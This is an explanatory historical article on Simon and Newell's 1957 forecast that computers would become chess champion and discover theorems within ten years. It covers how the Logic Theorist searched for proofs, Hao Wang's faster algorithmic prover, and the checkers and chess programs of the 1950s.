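# Simon and Newell's 1957 predictions of a computer chess champion and machine-discovered theorems within ten years

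## What Simon and Newell predicted in November 1957

Herbert Simon made four predictions about digital computers in a talk in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, whose content he had worked out with Allen Newell. Within ten years, a computer would become world chess champion, another would find and prove an important new theorem, another would write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. No computer beat a reigning world champion in a chess match until 1997, almost thirty years after their deadline. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have long used the episode as a warning against overconfidence.

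Simon gave the talk after dinner at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America's twelfth national meeting. Operations research is the use of mathematics to improve decisions in organisations, such as scheduling, stock control and logistics. The society's journal printed the address early in 1958 as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. In a note to the printed version, Simon and Newell (1958) explained that Simon had presented the paper but that its content was joint, and jokingly cited Genesis 27:22 as their precedent: "The voice is Jacob's voice, but the hands are the hands of Esau." The forecasts therefore belonged to both men, though later writers often credit Simon alone.

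Simon had trained as a political scientist and taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, now Carnegie Mellon University. Before he worked with computers, he had studied the limits on what people in organisations can know and calculate when they make decisions, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon*. Newell had studied physics and some mathematics, and was affiliated with both Carnegie and the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California. Simon, Newell and J. C. Shaw of RAND had already written the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that searched for proofs in propositional logic.

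### The four predictions and their conditions

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, printed the whole list when he set out to compare it with the field's progress. Within ten years, Simon said:

1. A digital computer will be world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition".
2. A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
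3. A computer will write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value".
4. Most psychological theories will take the form of programs "or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

Ten years from the talk is November 1967, the deadline that Dreyfus also used. (Some later writers count from publication and arrive at 1968.)

A good deal of the later argument over whether the predictions came true depends on their conditions. On a strict reading, in which every condition in the wording must be met, the chess prediction requires a computer to win the championship if it is allowed to enter, even if it already plays better than any human. The clause about the rules covers the case in which the chess authorities keep machines out. On a lenient reading, in which the nearest achievement in the spirit of the prediction counts, only playing strength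 matters.

The theorem forecast is shorter but has more conditions. "Discover and prove" suggests that the computer must come up with the statement as well as the proof, so a machine that proves an existing conjecture has arguably met only half of that requirement. The theorem must also be new and important, and mathematicians sometimes revise their judgement of what is important. The music forecast, unlike the theorem forecast, specifies who the judges are, but not how many critics must agree or whether they should know that a machine wrote the piece.

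The psychology forecast differs from the others because it concerns the form that scientists' theories would take, not a feat by a machine. Its last words require the "qualitative statements" to be about programs. Without that restriction, nearly every verbal theory in psychology would have satisfied the forecast before Simon made it.

Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, wanted a theory of problem solving to predict how a person would perform on a specified task, identify the processes and mechanisms involved, and account for incidental phenomena. A program can literally predict performance, because the researcher can run it on the same problem as a human subject and compare the two sequences of steps. Decades later Simon still held that a program could be a theory, in letters that Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein quote in *Herbert Simon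 on mind as computer*. He refused to call the computer a metaphor for the mind, and he likened programs to the differential equations of physics. The comparison is fairly exact. A differential equation determines how a system changes given its present state, and a program determines, in discrete steps, the next state from the present one and any input.

### From well-structured problems to heuristics

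The forecasts came near the end of an argument about operations research and are easier to understand in that context. In 1998 the philosopher William Rapaport, who was writing about the Turing test (in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation), asked Simon for the source of the chess prediction. Simon replied, in an exchange titled *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, that the four predictions had nothing to do with that test, and told him to read the entire article to see the reasons for them.

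The article opens with a brief history of Charles Babbage's work designing mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, according to the University at Buffalo's *What Is a Computer?* (2013). Simon then begins his main argument by distinguishing two sorts of problem. In passages reprinted on the economics blog Conversable Economist, he calls a problem well-structured if one can state it explicitly and in numbers, and then solve it by "known and feasible computational techniques". A company deciding how much to ship from each warehouse to each shop has such a problem. The quantities are numbers, the goal is the lowest total cost, and a standard procedure finds the answer.

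An ill-structured problem fails this test, and Simon described several ways it can do so. The variables may not be numbers. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, "is searching for words, not numbers". The goal may be vague, as when someone has to judge the quality of a school system or a public relations department. Or there may be no algorithm, by which Simon meant a systematic procedure that is sure to solve a problem of a given kind. He thought that for most practical problems nobody had an algorithm that could be run.

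The word "feasible" is important here, as a small example (not from the talk) shows. Suppose a workshop must run 20 jobs on one machine, and the cost of resetting the machine depends on which job follows which. An algorithm that adds up the costs for every possible order and keeps the lowest is certain to find the cheapest one. But 20 jobs have 20! orders, about 2.4 × 10^18, and a computer that checked a million of them each second, far faster than any machine of 1957, would need some 77,000 years. A foreman might instead always pick whichever remaining job has the cheapest reset. This would give him a decent schedule in a minute, but no assurance that it was the best one.

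The foreman's rule is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that shortens a search without guaranteeing a solution. Newell had learned the idea as a student at Stanford from the mathematician George Pólya, whose book *How to Solve It* describes how people find proofs. In a memoir of Newell that the National Academy of Sciences (2024) keeps online, Simon defined heuristic as "the art of guided search" and said that their shared fascination with it helped them find common ground when they met in 1952. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, Simon came to the idea through his work on "satisficing", his name for taking an option that is good enough when finding the best one would take too much effort.

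Chess is ill-structured by this standard. Its rules and goal are exact, but it has no feasible algorithm, since the lines of play multiply much as the workshop's schedules do. Theorem-proving is similar as long as someone has already said what to prove. Music lacks an exact goal as well as a feasible algorithm, because no formula defines what the critics want. The predictions therefore covered quite different kinds of difficulty, and success in chess would not by itself have been much reason to expect success in music.

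Simon told the audience that most decisions executives face, and certainly most of the very important ones, lie nearer the ill-structured end of a spectrum. (Simon (1973), in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, later argued that there is "no real boundary" between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and that many problems usually treated as well-structured are not.) Operations research had therefore, he said, helped factory managers and production clerks much more than vice-presidents or boards. Managers still settled business policy, and the design of the organisation itself, by hunch and experience. This was a fairly blunt thing to say at the society's own banquet, but it led into the promise of the talk's title, which called heuristic problem solving the next advance in operations research.

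The promise rested on the observation that people solve ill-structured problems without algorithms. If researchers could find out how, they could write the method as a program. Simon said that research was already "dissolving the mystery" of human problem solving, and that he and his colleagues had "the elements of a theory" of it, which they could use both to understand how people think and to make a computer do the same. He said they knew how to program computers to solve ill-structured problems "at least in a limited area", and to learn to solve them. From this he drew his boldest general conclusion, that humans no longer had a monopoly on intuition, insight and learning, because any large, fast computer could be programmed to show them too.

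That conclusion depends on what intuition is. Simon thought that a manager's intuition consists of heuristics she cannot put into words. If so, a program that searches by heuristics already has a modest amount of intuition and needs only more heuristics to have the rest. If intuition is something else, the programs of 1957 were evidence about a limited class of puzzles and showed little about how managers make decisions. Much of the dispute that followed was over whether Simon's view was justified.

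Simon called his own assertions "very strong" and warned the audience that successful heuristic programs "are still very few". His examples included the Logic Theorist, programs for checkers and chess, one that learned to tell letters apart, one that designed small electric motors, and a computer in Illinois that composed music. He based the ten-year forecasts on these developments and on the pace of research.

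### The claim without a date

After the list, Simon said there were "now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". He said their ability to do these things would grow rapidly until, "in a visible future", the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". People have quoted this passage almost as often as the predictions.

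Simon also said that in a "visible future" machines would be able to take on every kind of problem that people take on. Unlike the four predictions, which were for the next ten years, this claim has no date. A "visible future" presumably means one that a person can already make out, which might be ten years off or fifty. The commentary in Conversable Economist more or less merges the claim with the predictions when it describes Simon and Newell as expecting extreme changes within about ten years and then observes that, in 2020, the world was still some distance from the future they had predicted. The claim is the closest the talk comes to a forecast of what people now call artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It is somewhat weaker than that, because Simon described the range of problems machines would handle but not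 how well they would handle them.

Dreyfus may have unintentionally added to the confusion. He quoted the passage before the four predictions, reversing their order in the talk. Someone reading them in his order could easily think the ten-year limit applied to everything.

### The restatement of 1958

Within a year Simon and Newell returned to their forecasts in print, and this second version has also caused some trouble. Dreyfus quotes it in his history of chess programs, just after describing the program that Newell, Shaw and Simon presented in 1958. He writes that Simon, on the basis of this success, "revised his earlier prediction".

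The quotation comes from *The Processes of Creative Thinking*, which Stanford University's archive record attributes to Newell and Simon (1959). Stanford's copy is dated 28 January 1959. Dreyfus's bibliography dates the same RAND paper, P-1320, to 16 September 1958 and adds Shaw as an author. In the quoted passage, *The Processes of Creative Thinking* first repeats a prediction made "in another place" that within ten years a computer would find and prove "an important mathematical theorem" and write music "regarded as aesthetically significant". It then adds a "further prediction" that existing programs would need "only moderate extrapolation" to reach the extra problem-solving power needed for "such simulation".

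The further prediction was about "such simulation". The phrase points back to the paper's subject, creative thinking, which the paper treats as a special kind of problem solving. The natural reading is that the authors meant the simulation of human creative thinking by computer, and they were saying that their existing programs were most of the way to being strong enough for it. The prediction was not about the chess championship, and chess comes up only once, where the authors cite their experience with "the heuristics of logic and chess" as a reason for confidence.

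Dreyfus was therefore wrong to call this a revision, at least if he meant a revision of the chess forecast, as the placement of his remark suggests. The paper did not mention that forecast, let alone change its date or terms. Dreyfus still held Simon and Newell to the original, remarking a few pages later that no program could yet play even amateur chess, with the championship "only two years away".

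The 1958 sentence is in one respect bolder than any of the 1957 predictions, because it estimates how far the field still had to go. The 1957 talk had based its dates on how fast the field was moving. The 1958 sentence called the remaining gap moderate, based partly on a chess program that its own authors described as "not yet fully debugged".

The changes of wording in the first sentence probably matter less. Without "new", a computer that rediscovered a known theorem might seem to qualify, and "regarded as aesthetically significant" doesn't mention critics. The list also omits psychology, as well as chess. But the paper is on another subject and only summarises a forecast the authors had published elsewhere. Nothing in the passage suggests that they meant to loosen the forecast, so it should be judged by its 1957 wording.

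## How the Logic Theorist found proofs, and what it showed

The Logic Theorist was the only program Simon mentioned in the talk for which he and Newell could already report a full set of experiments. According to Moews and Shrager's *Executable Archaeology* (2026), the project began as a plan for a chess program, turned to geometry in October 1955, and soon afterwards moved to symbolic logic, because geometry would have meant simulating diagrams and eyesight. They took the logic from *Principia Mathematica*, largely because a copy "happened to sit in my bookshelf", as Simon recalled in a passage quoted in History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*.

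Simon (1997), in *Allen Newell*, dated the first working version of the Logic Theorist to 15 December 1955, though it worked only on paper. In January he told his students that he and Newell had "invented a thinking machine" over the Christmas holiday, a story retold by Turkle (1991) in *Dangerous Thoughts . . . And Machines With Big Ideas*. One evening that month, before any computer had run the program, he gave index cards to his wife, their three children and some graduate students, and each acted out one subroutine or part of the memory, according to *The Primal Scene of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). JOHNNIAC, RAND's computer, produced its first proof in August 1956.

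### Theorems, axioms and an endless list

Propositional logic deals with whole statements and the few words that join them. Letters such as p and q stand for statements that are either true or false. The sign ~ means "not", ∨ means "or" (one or the other or both), and ⊃ means "implies". A formula is a theorem if it comes out true whatever the truth of its letters, as p ∨ ~p does. Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell began *Principia Mathematica* (1910–1913), their attempt to derive mathematics from logic, with this small system. They took five formulas as axioms:

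- 1.2: (p ∨ p) ⊃ p
- 1.3: q ⊃ (p ∨ q)
- 1.4: (p ∨ q) ⊃ (q ∨ p)
- 1.5: (p ∨ (q ∨ r)) ⊃ (q ∨ (p ∨ r))
- 1.6: (q ⊃ r) ⊃ ((p ∨ q) ⊃ (p ∨ r))

They also defined p ⊃ q as short for ~p ∨ q, so a proof can swap one for the other. Chapter 2 derives some sixty theorems from the axioms and this definition by two main rules. Substitution replaces every occurrence of a letter with any one formula. Detachment derives b from the lines a and a ⊃ b. Theorem 2.01 needs only substitution and the definition. Substituting ~p for p in axiom 1.2 gives (~p ∨ ~p) ⊃ ~p, which by the definition is (p ⊃ ~p) ⊃ ~p.

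Anyone can check such a proof in seconds, but finding one is harder because there are infinitely many formulas to substitute and the axioms don't show which will be useful. One sure method is to list every proof, shortest first, until the wanted theorem turns up. Newell, Shaw and Simon called this the British Museum algorithm, and in *Empirical Explorations of the Logic Theory Machine* (1957) they estimated how long it would take. Even when they left out detachment and all complicated substitutions, the list held 42 theorems after four steps, 115 after six and 246 after eight. Only six of the first thousand or so were among the theorems Whitehead and Russell stated in chapter 2. Newell, Shaw and Simon guessed that covering the whole chapter might take a hundred million proofs and hundreds of thousands of years. They spoke of thousands of years for theorem 2.45 alone, in a passage that the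 logician Hao Wang quoted against them in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960).

### Working backwards from the theorem

The Logic Theorist started from the other end, with the formula it had to prove, and looked for something already known that would lead there. It had three methods for this:

- Substitution: find an axiom or earlier theorem that becomes the target when formulas replace its letters.
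- Detachment: to prove b, find a known theorem of the form a ⊃ b, then try to prove a.
- Chaining: to prove a ⊃ c, find a known theorem a ⊃ b, then try to prove b ⊃ c. (It could also begin at the right-hand end, with a known b ⊃ c.)

Detachment and chaining replace the original problem with a subproblem that may be easier. The program first tried to solve each subproblem by substitution. If that failed, it put the subproblem on a list and later applied all the methods to it in turn. The search ended when the program found a proof or ran out of time, memory or subproblems.

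Every method searched the known theorems, and comparing two formulas in full was slow. The program therefore applied a quick similarity test first. For each side of an implication, it counted the total letters, the distinct letters and the levels of nested brackets. It compared two formulas in full only if these counts agreed. The test was a heuristic in the sense of the talk because it saved a good deal of work but could discard a theorem that would have led to a proof.

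Theorem 2.08, p ⊃ p ("p implies p"), is about as short as a theorem can be. It is obvious to anyone who knows what "implies" means, but the program had to prove it using only the axioms and theorems 2.01 to 2.07. The search goes roughly as follows, though a real run would probably meet more dead ends.

1. Substitution. The target has a single letter on each side. Every axiom and earlier theorem has at least two letters on one side or the other, so the similarity test rejects them all.
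2. Detachment, with theorem 2.02, q ⊃ (p ⊃ q). Putting p for q gives p ⊃ (p ⊃ p), whose right side is the target. That leaves p to prove, and p by itself is no theorem, so this line is dead.
3. Detachment, with axiom 1.4. By the definition the target is also ~p ∨ p, and the axiom yields it from p ∨ ~p. This is true, but it is theorem 2.11, which comes later in the book. The program can only put it on the list.
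4. Chaining, with axiom 1.3. The axiom gives p ⊃ (q ∨ p), which leaves (q ∨ p) ⊃ p. That is false when q is true and p is false.
5. Chaining, with theorem 2.07, p ⊃ (p ∨ p). What remains is (p ∨ p) ⊃ p, which is axiom 1.2. The proof is complete.

The program reached p ∨ p without being told to, by trying formulas that looked similar and dropping those that failed. Simon later insisted that it was therefore not a "deduction machine", and that finding a proof, like any other discovery, is a process of selective search. His description is accurate, although this search covered only a dozen formulas.

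### Thirty-eight theorems out of fifty-two

Newell, Shaw and Simon gave the program the first 52 theorems of chapter 2 in order. For each one, the program could use all the earlier theorems, including any it had failed to prove, so an early failure did not hinder later proofs. The program proved 38 of the 52. A proof of theorem 2.45, ~(p ∨ q) ⊃ ~p, took 12 minutes. On theorem 2.31, which only moves the brackets in a chain of "or"s, the program reported failure after 23 minutes.

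Most of the 14 failures came when the program reached its limit of time or memory, so it might have proved some of those theorems on a bigger machine. However, its designers knew that it could never prove theorem 2.13, p ∨ ~~~p, and they suspected the same of one other. Theorem 2.13 follows from p ∨ ~p if one may replace part of a formula with something which that part implies, but the Logic Theorist had no method for doing this on one side of an "or".

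These figures rested on the authors' own reports for almost seventy years. In 2026 Moews transcribed the version of the program published in 1956, which people had only simulated by hand, and made it work on a computer. This took nontrivial repairs; one routine, for example, would endlessly replace a letter with a formula containing that same letter. The repaired program, which stopped opening new subproblems after 50 attempts at substitution, proved 40 of the same 52 theorems. A 1963 version written for teaching proved 33, not counting two doubtful proofs. (*Executable Archaeology* (Shrager, 2026), an earlier paper with the same main title, reports 16 proofs out of 23 in a separate trial of the teaching version, on a different list and with tighter limits.) The 1957 figure therefore looks quite believable. However, Newell and Simon had been too hopeful in May 1956 when they inferred from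 the hand simulations that the program would prove the chapter's theorems.

### A shorter proof, and two letters from Russell

The program's most famous result, its proof of theorem 2.85, was not part of that experiment. The theorem is that if "p or q" implies "p or r", then either p is true or q implies r. Pratt (2011), in *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?*, counts six rather obscure steps in Whitehead and Russell's proof, with appeals to three earlier theorems. The Logic Theorist found a shorter, more direct proof. Shrager's earlier paper, like many accounts, counts it among the 38 successes, but the experiment's 52 theorems end at 2.64.

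It was a new proof of a very elementary fact, as Pratt shows. If p is true, both halves of the theorem are true, so the theorem holds. If p is false, both halves reduce to "q implies r", and the theorem only means that this implies itself. Whitehead and Russell needed six steps because they had to reason from their axioms. The program found a shorter proof under the same rules, and nobody had programmed that proof into it.

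Simon wrote to Russell about the work twice. He enclosed the paper on the program with the first letter, which BRACERS (2014), the catalogue of Russell's correspondence, dates to 2 October 1956. According to Turkle, Simon claimed in that letter that the proofs involved "genuine 'discovery'". Russell answered a month later that he was delighted to hear *Principia* could now be done by machinery, and wished he and Whitehead had known "before we both wasted ten years doing it by hand". He added, according to the catalogue's entry for his reply (2004), that he was willing to believe "everything in deductive logic can be done by a machine".

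The second exchange took place in September 1957, two months before the talk. Simon told Russell that in one case the machine had created a "beautifully simple proof" to replace a far more complex one, and joked that perhaps schoolboys should not hear of it. In the extract in *Bertrand Russell Quotes*, he adds that the learned man and the wise man are not always the same person. Russell agreed about the schoolboys, asking how anyone could expect them to learn sums when they knew that machines did them better. He also thanked Simon for an "exact demonstration" of the old saying that wisdom and erudition are different things.

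Russell's replies to Simon are poor evidence of how good he thought the program was. He was 85 and was being gracious to a stranger who had written to tell him that a computer had improved on work he had done half a century earlier. Histories of AI tend to report that he responded with delight, a word he did use. But Lewis, in *Problem-Solving*, a review of Simon's autobiography for a journal of Russell studies, finds a "sardonic touch" in both replies and thinks Simon missed it. That seems right, at least for the remark about wisdom and erudition.

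Newell, Shaw and Simon also wrote up the new proof as a short note, with "L. T." as first author. The working-paper version is dated 13 January 1958. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected the note, for reasons that remain uncertain. One account, repeated in *The Logic Theorist and its children*, is that the journal would not publish a paper co-written by a machine. The other is that the editor thought a new proof of an elementary theorem was too minor to print, whoever had found it. Pratt searched for a source that would settle the matter and found none.

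The second reason would have been an ordinary one for a logic journal. A shorter proof of one of *Principia*'s easier theorems taught logicians nothing about logic, and its interest lay in how it was found. In September 1957 the same journal had published a review of the first paper on the program, in which the logician Andrzej Ehrenfeucht complained of missing definitions and compared the text to "hieroglyphic writing". Logicians do not seem to have been very impressed, and the next logician to write about the Logic Theorist had a faster program.

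### Wang's program

Wang spent the summer of 1958 at IBM's research laboratory in Poughkeepsie, New York, where he wrote three programs for an IBM 704 computer. The first proved all 52 theorems in less than five minutes. Most of that time went to reading cards and printing, and the calculation took under half a minute. The program then proved all of the roughly 220 theorems of propositional logic in the first five chapters of *Principia* in 37 minutes.

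| | Logic Theorist | Wang's program |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | JOHNNIAC | IBM 704 |
| First 52 theorems | 38 proved | 52 proved, in under 5 minutes |
| Theorem 2.45 | proved in 12 minutes | proved in about 3 seconds |
| Theorem 2.31 | failed after 23 minutes | proved in about 6 seconds |

Wang's program was faster partly because it ran on the IBM 704, a faster machine. It never failed because its algorithm was guaranteed to succeed given enough time, whatever the speed of the machine.

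The method, which Wang adapted from work by the logicians Jacques Herbrand and Gerhard Gentzen, takes a formula apart. Each line has an arrow in the middle with a list of formulas on either side, and the line is true if some formula on the left is false or some formula on the right is true. Ten rules, two for each of the five connectives, say how to remove a connective without changing whether the line holds. A "not", for instance, disappears when its formula moves to the other side of the arrow, and an "or" on the right becomes a comma. When only single letters are left, the line is true exactly if some letter stands on both sides. For theorem 2.45 the work is this:

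1. ~(P ∨ Q) → ~P
2. → ~P, P ∨ Q
3. P → P ∨ Q
4. P → P, Q

P is on both sides, so the theorem holds, and the four lines read from bottom to top are its proof. The method needs no search because it always removes the leftmost connective next. It must end because each step leaves fewer connectives. If a line of single letters fails the final check, it shows how to make the original formula false.

Some of the procedure's rules split a line in two, so a formula with k connectives can need up to 2^(k+1) − 1 lines. Wang gave an example with 13 occurrences of "if and only if", whose full proof would run to about 16,000 lines. His machine reached the answer in less than half an hour without printing the lines, but each additional "if and only if" would double the work. The method was feasible for *Principia* because the longest of these theorems has only 36 symbols.

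Wang granted that people would call the comparison unfair because the two approaches were so different, but he thought it exposed "a fundamental inadequacy" in Newell, Shaw and Simon's. He wrote that there was no need to kill a chicken with a butcher's knife, and that they had "failed even to kill the chicken with their butcher's knife". He also objected that they had made heuristics look good by comparing them with the British Museum algorithm, about the worst systematic method anyone could devise, when much better ones existed. He disliked the word "heuristic" because it suggested an art of discovery but often meant only a method without a guarantee.

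This criticism challenged the central point of Simon's argument at the banquet, that heuristics were for problems with no feasible algorithm. Wang had shown that the problems in the Logic Theorist's main experiment did have one. The oldest algorithm for them, the truth table, tries every combination of true and false and was well known in 1957. Newell, Shaw and Simon knew about it but set it aside because it did not produce "a proof in the meaning of Whitehead and Russell", that is, a derivation from the axioms. Wang replied that his own program printed proofs, and he could not see why they were less acceptable.

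Wang did not reject heuristics altogether, but he thought the case for them should wait for a domain with no general algorithm, or no efficient one, such as number theory. The next part of *Principia*, which adds "all" and "some" to the logic, had looked like another such domain. Wang was surprised to find that every theorem there fell within a portion of the logic that an algorithm could handle, and his third program, still unfinished, proved about 85 per cent of them in an hour. His results therefore show that the Logic Theorist experiment was a poor test of whether heuristics were needed, not that heuristics are useless.

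### The defence that the program modelled people

Simon's answer, in a recollection quoted by History of Information, does not name Wang. He wrote that there was "no intention of making a contribution to symbolic logic". He said the important thing was to show that a computer could solve problems in a complex, non-numerical domain by the kind of heuristic search people use. He added that the system of *Principia* was already out of date.

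The record from the time supports his defence and suggests that he did not change the goal after being beaten. The first paper on the program, in 1956, described its heuristics as similar to those observed in human problem solving. Simon's first letter to Russell, which Lewis quotes, introduced the work as "simulating certain human problem-solving processes", two years before Wang wrote his program. In 1958 Newell and colleagues presented the ideas behind it to psychologists in *Psychological Review*. Pratt accepts the defence. As Pratt reads the dispute, Wang wanted to know how a human or machine might best find these proofs and could choose convenient axioms, while Newell and Simon had to use Whitehead and Russell's because they were studying how people cope with that particular task.

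If so, a critic should ask whether the program resembled people. By the time of the talk, Simon and Newell had reason to think that the resemblance was incomplete. In early 1957 they had begun recording people thinking aloud as they solved logic problems. That summer, one subject's record gave them a technique the Logic Theorist lacked, which was to find the difference between the current formula and the goal and then pick a step that reduces it. The technique became the basis of their next program, the General Problem Solver.

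The defence also doesn't cover all of the talk's predictions. It supports the Logic Theorist as a model of human thinking, and so supports the prediction about psychological theories. But the chess and theorem predictions were about what computers would achieve, and neither requires a machine to think as people do. For those predictions, a program that fails on 14 easy theorems is at a real disadvantage against one that fails on none, even if its failures resemble human ones.

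Although Wang disagreed with Simon about the method, his result made the theorem prediction more plausible. He expected his own line of work to lead to "machine proofs of difficult new theorems" in the "not too remote future", which is close to what Simon had forecast, though Wang set no date. Someone convinced by Wang in 1960 could still have expected Simon to be right by 1967.

### Proving theorems and choosing them

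The Logic Theorist had not yet done what the prediction required, which was to discover a theorem. It showed in 1957 that a computer could search for proofs of theorems that people already knew. It could sometimes find a proof that nobody had programmed into it, and nobody had published the proof it found of theorem 2.85. This was new, and a fair reason to expect better provers. But the program took its theorems from Whitehead and Russell, which gave it help that a mathematician working on an open problem doesn't have. They had already decided that each theorem was true and worth stating, and had ordered the theorems so that the proof of one often needed only those just before it, as 2.08 needs 2.07.

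Wang's second program was a first attempt at finding nontrivial theorems by machine. It built formulas from the basic symbols, tested them, and used a few simple rules to discard trivial theorems. In an hour it tested about 14,000 formulas and stored about 1,000 theorems. A full run would have tested half a million formulas in about 40 hours, and about one in fourteen would have been a theorem. Wang called the result disappointing because his rules discarded far too few theorems. After a few hours the machine had printed so many that he did not try to analyse them. The program could easily produce new theorems, but it had no way to identify important ones.

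## The chess, checkers and pattern programs, and the step from them to a ten-year forecast

Apart from the Logic Theorist, the programs Simon mentioned at the banquet were other people's work, and he gave each of them a sentence or less. In the extracts on Conversable Economist, he called one computer's checkers "pretty fair" and credited a few others with only the "rudiments" of chess. These descriptions were modest and fairly accurate, but the predictions that followed were much bolder than the evidence for them.

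### Letters, motors and checkers

Simon credited the letter program to Oliver Selfridge and G. P. Dinneen, who worked at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and described it at a computer conference in Los Angeles in March 1955. The computer received each letter as a 90 × 90 grid of dark and light points. One operation, averaging, made a point dark if enough of its neighbours were dark, which removed specks and filled small gaps. Another, edging, kept only the points where dark met light. Selfridge and Dinneen copied both from what physiologists knew of the eye. After a sequence of such operations, the computer could count the separate blobs left on the grid. Selfridge proposed that the computer try many sequences on labelled examples and keep those whose counts distinguished one letter from another.

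This was learning of a kind, but people had chosen the operations and labelled the examples, and the task Simon mentioned was telling an O from an A. Newell heard Selfridge describe the work at RAND in the autumn of 1954 and later called the talk his conversion experience. He began designing a chess machine soon afterwards.

Much less is known about the motor program. Simon said only that a computer was designing small standard electric motors for a manufacturer, "from customer specifications to the final design". He didn't name the manufacturer or explain the method. The task may well have met his own definition of well-structured, since a customer's requirements for a standard motor are mostly numbers and engineers have formulas for meeting them. If so, the program was good evidence that computers could do useful design work, but not that they could solve ill-structured problems.

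The checkers program belonged to Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. It used game-tree search, which means that it looked ahead through the possible moves and replies, rated the positions it reached, and chose the move with the best result it could count on against good play. The rating was a weighted sum of features of the position, such as the difference in pieces and the freedom to move:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

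Here each x measures a feature and each w is its weight. Samuel gave the program two ways to improve.

The simpler method was rote learning. The program stored positions it had met, with the scores it had computed for them by looking ahead. If a later search ended at a stored position, the program used the stored score. For example, when a search three plies deep (a ply is one move by one player) ended at a position whose score came from an earlier three-ply search, the program in effect looked six plies ahead while searching only three.

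The other method adjusted the weights. Suppose the formula rates the current position at +2, but a search of the moves ahead gives only −1. The formula's rating was too high, so the program reduces the weight of the features that had counted in its favour and increases the weight of those that had counted against it. Samuel had the program play a copy of itself whose weights stayed fixed. When the learning version won, the copy took over its weights and the process started again. Nobody had to tell the program which moves were good, because it used the results of the deeper search to correct the formula.

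Samuel did not publish the details of his checkers program until 1959, so few people at the banquet could have judged them. According to Dreyfus, the program could play "a fairly interesting game" by 1955, and after several improvements it beat a former Connecticut champion. This was the best evidence Simon had that a program could start weak and become strong. But checkers offers far fewer choices than chess, partly because a player who can capture must do so. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey he finished in 1960, Minsky estimated that searching every line of play would involve about 10^40 move choices in checkers and 10^120 in chess.

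Dreyfus also said that Samuel did not try to simulate human thinking. The strongest game-playing program of 1957 therefore drew little on the theory of human problem solving that Simon was presenting.

### Two chess programs that could beat a beginner

White has 20 possible first moves in chess and Black has 20 replies. There are 8,902 ways to play the first three plies and 197,281 ways to play the first four. A typical position in the middle of a game has 30 or more possible moves. A programmer in the 1950s could shrink the game, ignore most of the moves, or do both.

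A 1956 program from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, ran on a computer called MANIAC I and played chess on a six-by-six board without bishops. It examined every legal move to a depth of four plies, rated the final positions by counting pieces and available moves, and took about 12 minutes to choose a move. It lost to a strong player who had given up his queen at the start, and beat a young woman who had learned the rules about a week before. Newell, Shaw and Simon thought this encouraging for such a simple program. In their 1958 chess paper, which Dreyfus quotes, they wrote that "we have at least entered the arena of human play".

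Alex Bernstein, a programmer at IBM, and three colleagues kept the full board but ignored most of the moves. Their program for the IBM 704 ran a fixed series of tests on each position, such as whether the king was in check, whether either side could win a piece, and whether it could castle. It used the results to choose at most seven plausible moves. It repeated this for each side's replies to a depth of four plies, which gave up to 7^4 = 2,401 final positions and took about eight minutes. The danger was that the best move might not be among the seven, in which case the program would never consider it.

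Bernstein's program could defeat an inexperienced player, according to History of Information. Newell, Shaw and Simon called two of its games "passable amateur" play. *The History of Computer Chess Part 4 Alex Bernstein Continued* quotes Bernstein's less generous recollection that it played "a sort of respectable beginner's game" with the occasional remarkably good move.

Simon presumably had these computers in mind when he spoke of the "rudiments of chess". He didn't tell the audience that he and his colleagues were working on a chess program too.

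### Goals, move generators and the first good enough move

The program that Newell, Shaw and Simon were writing for JOHNNIAC applied the talk's theory to chess. A strong player notices that her king is exposed or that she could occupy the centre, and thinks about the few moves that bear on it instead of examining thousands of positions. The program was meant to work the same way.

Its designers divided chess into goals, in order of importance. They included keeping the king safe, not losing material (pieces and pawns), controlling the centre of the board and developing the pieces, which means bringing them out from their starting squares. Each goal had its own routines. A move generator proposed moves that served that goal and no others. Further routines worked out which replies might upset the goal and rated the result. The program chose a move in roughly these steps:

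1. Decide which goals matter in the present position.
2. Take the most important of them and let its generator propose a move.
3. Check the move against every goal, following captures and other forcing replies until the position is quiet enough to rate.
4. If the rating reaches a set level, play the move and stop.
5. Otherwise try the next proposal, and then the next goal. If nothing reaches the level, play the best move found.

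The program compared moves on the most important goal first and used the next goal only to break a tie. It did not add the ratings together, so better control of the centre could not make up for a lost knight.

A simplified opening shows how much this reduces the search. At the start of the game nothing threatens White's king or pieces, so those goals generate no moves. The centre goal generates a two-square advance of the queen's pawn. Black cannot punish this, so the program plays it after considering only one of its 20 legal moves. Suppose Black also advances his queen's pawn two squares. The centre goal now generates the same advance for White's king's pawn, but the material goal rules it out because Black could capture the pawn and White could not recapture. The centre goal then generates a move bringing out the queen's knight, which guards the square and prepares the pawn's advance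 for the next turn. The program finds this move acceptable and plays it, having examined two moves and a few replies.

Step 4 is Simon's satisficing. The move might not be the best, and the program did not check whether there was a better one. This let it examine only a few dozen positions, compared with a few thousand for Bernstein's program.

| | Los Alamos | Bernstein | Newell, Shaw and Simon |
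|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 6 × 6, no bishops | full | full |
| Moves considered | every legal move | at most seven | those a goal proposes |
| Depth | four plies | four plies | until the position is quiet |
| Move played | the best found | the best found | the first good enough |

All this described a design more than a working player. A year after the talk, the 1958 paper still said the program was not fully debugged, so the team could not "say very much about the behavior of the program". In the same year they wrote elsewhere that they had "written a program that plays chess", which Dreyfus thought misleading. The two statements are compatible if "written" means only that the code existed, but a reader would have taken the second to mean more.

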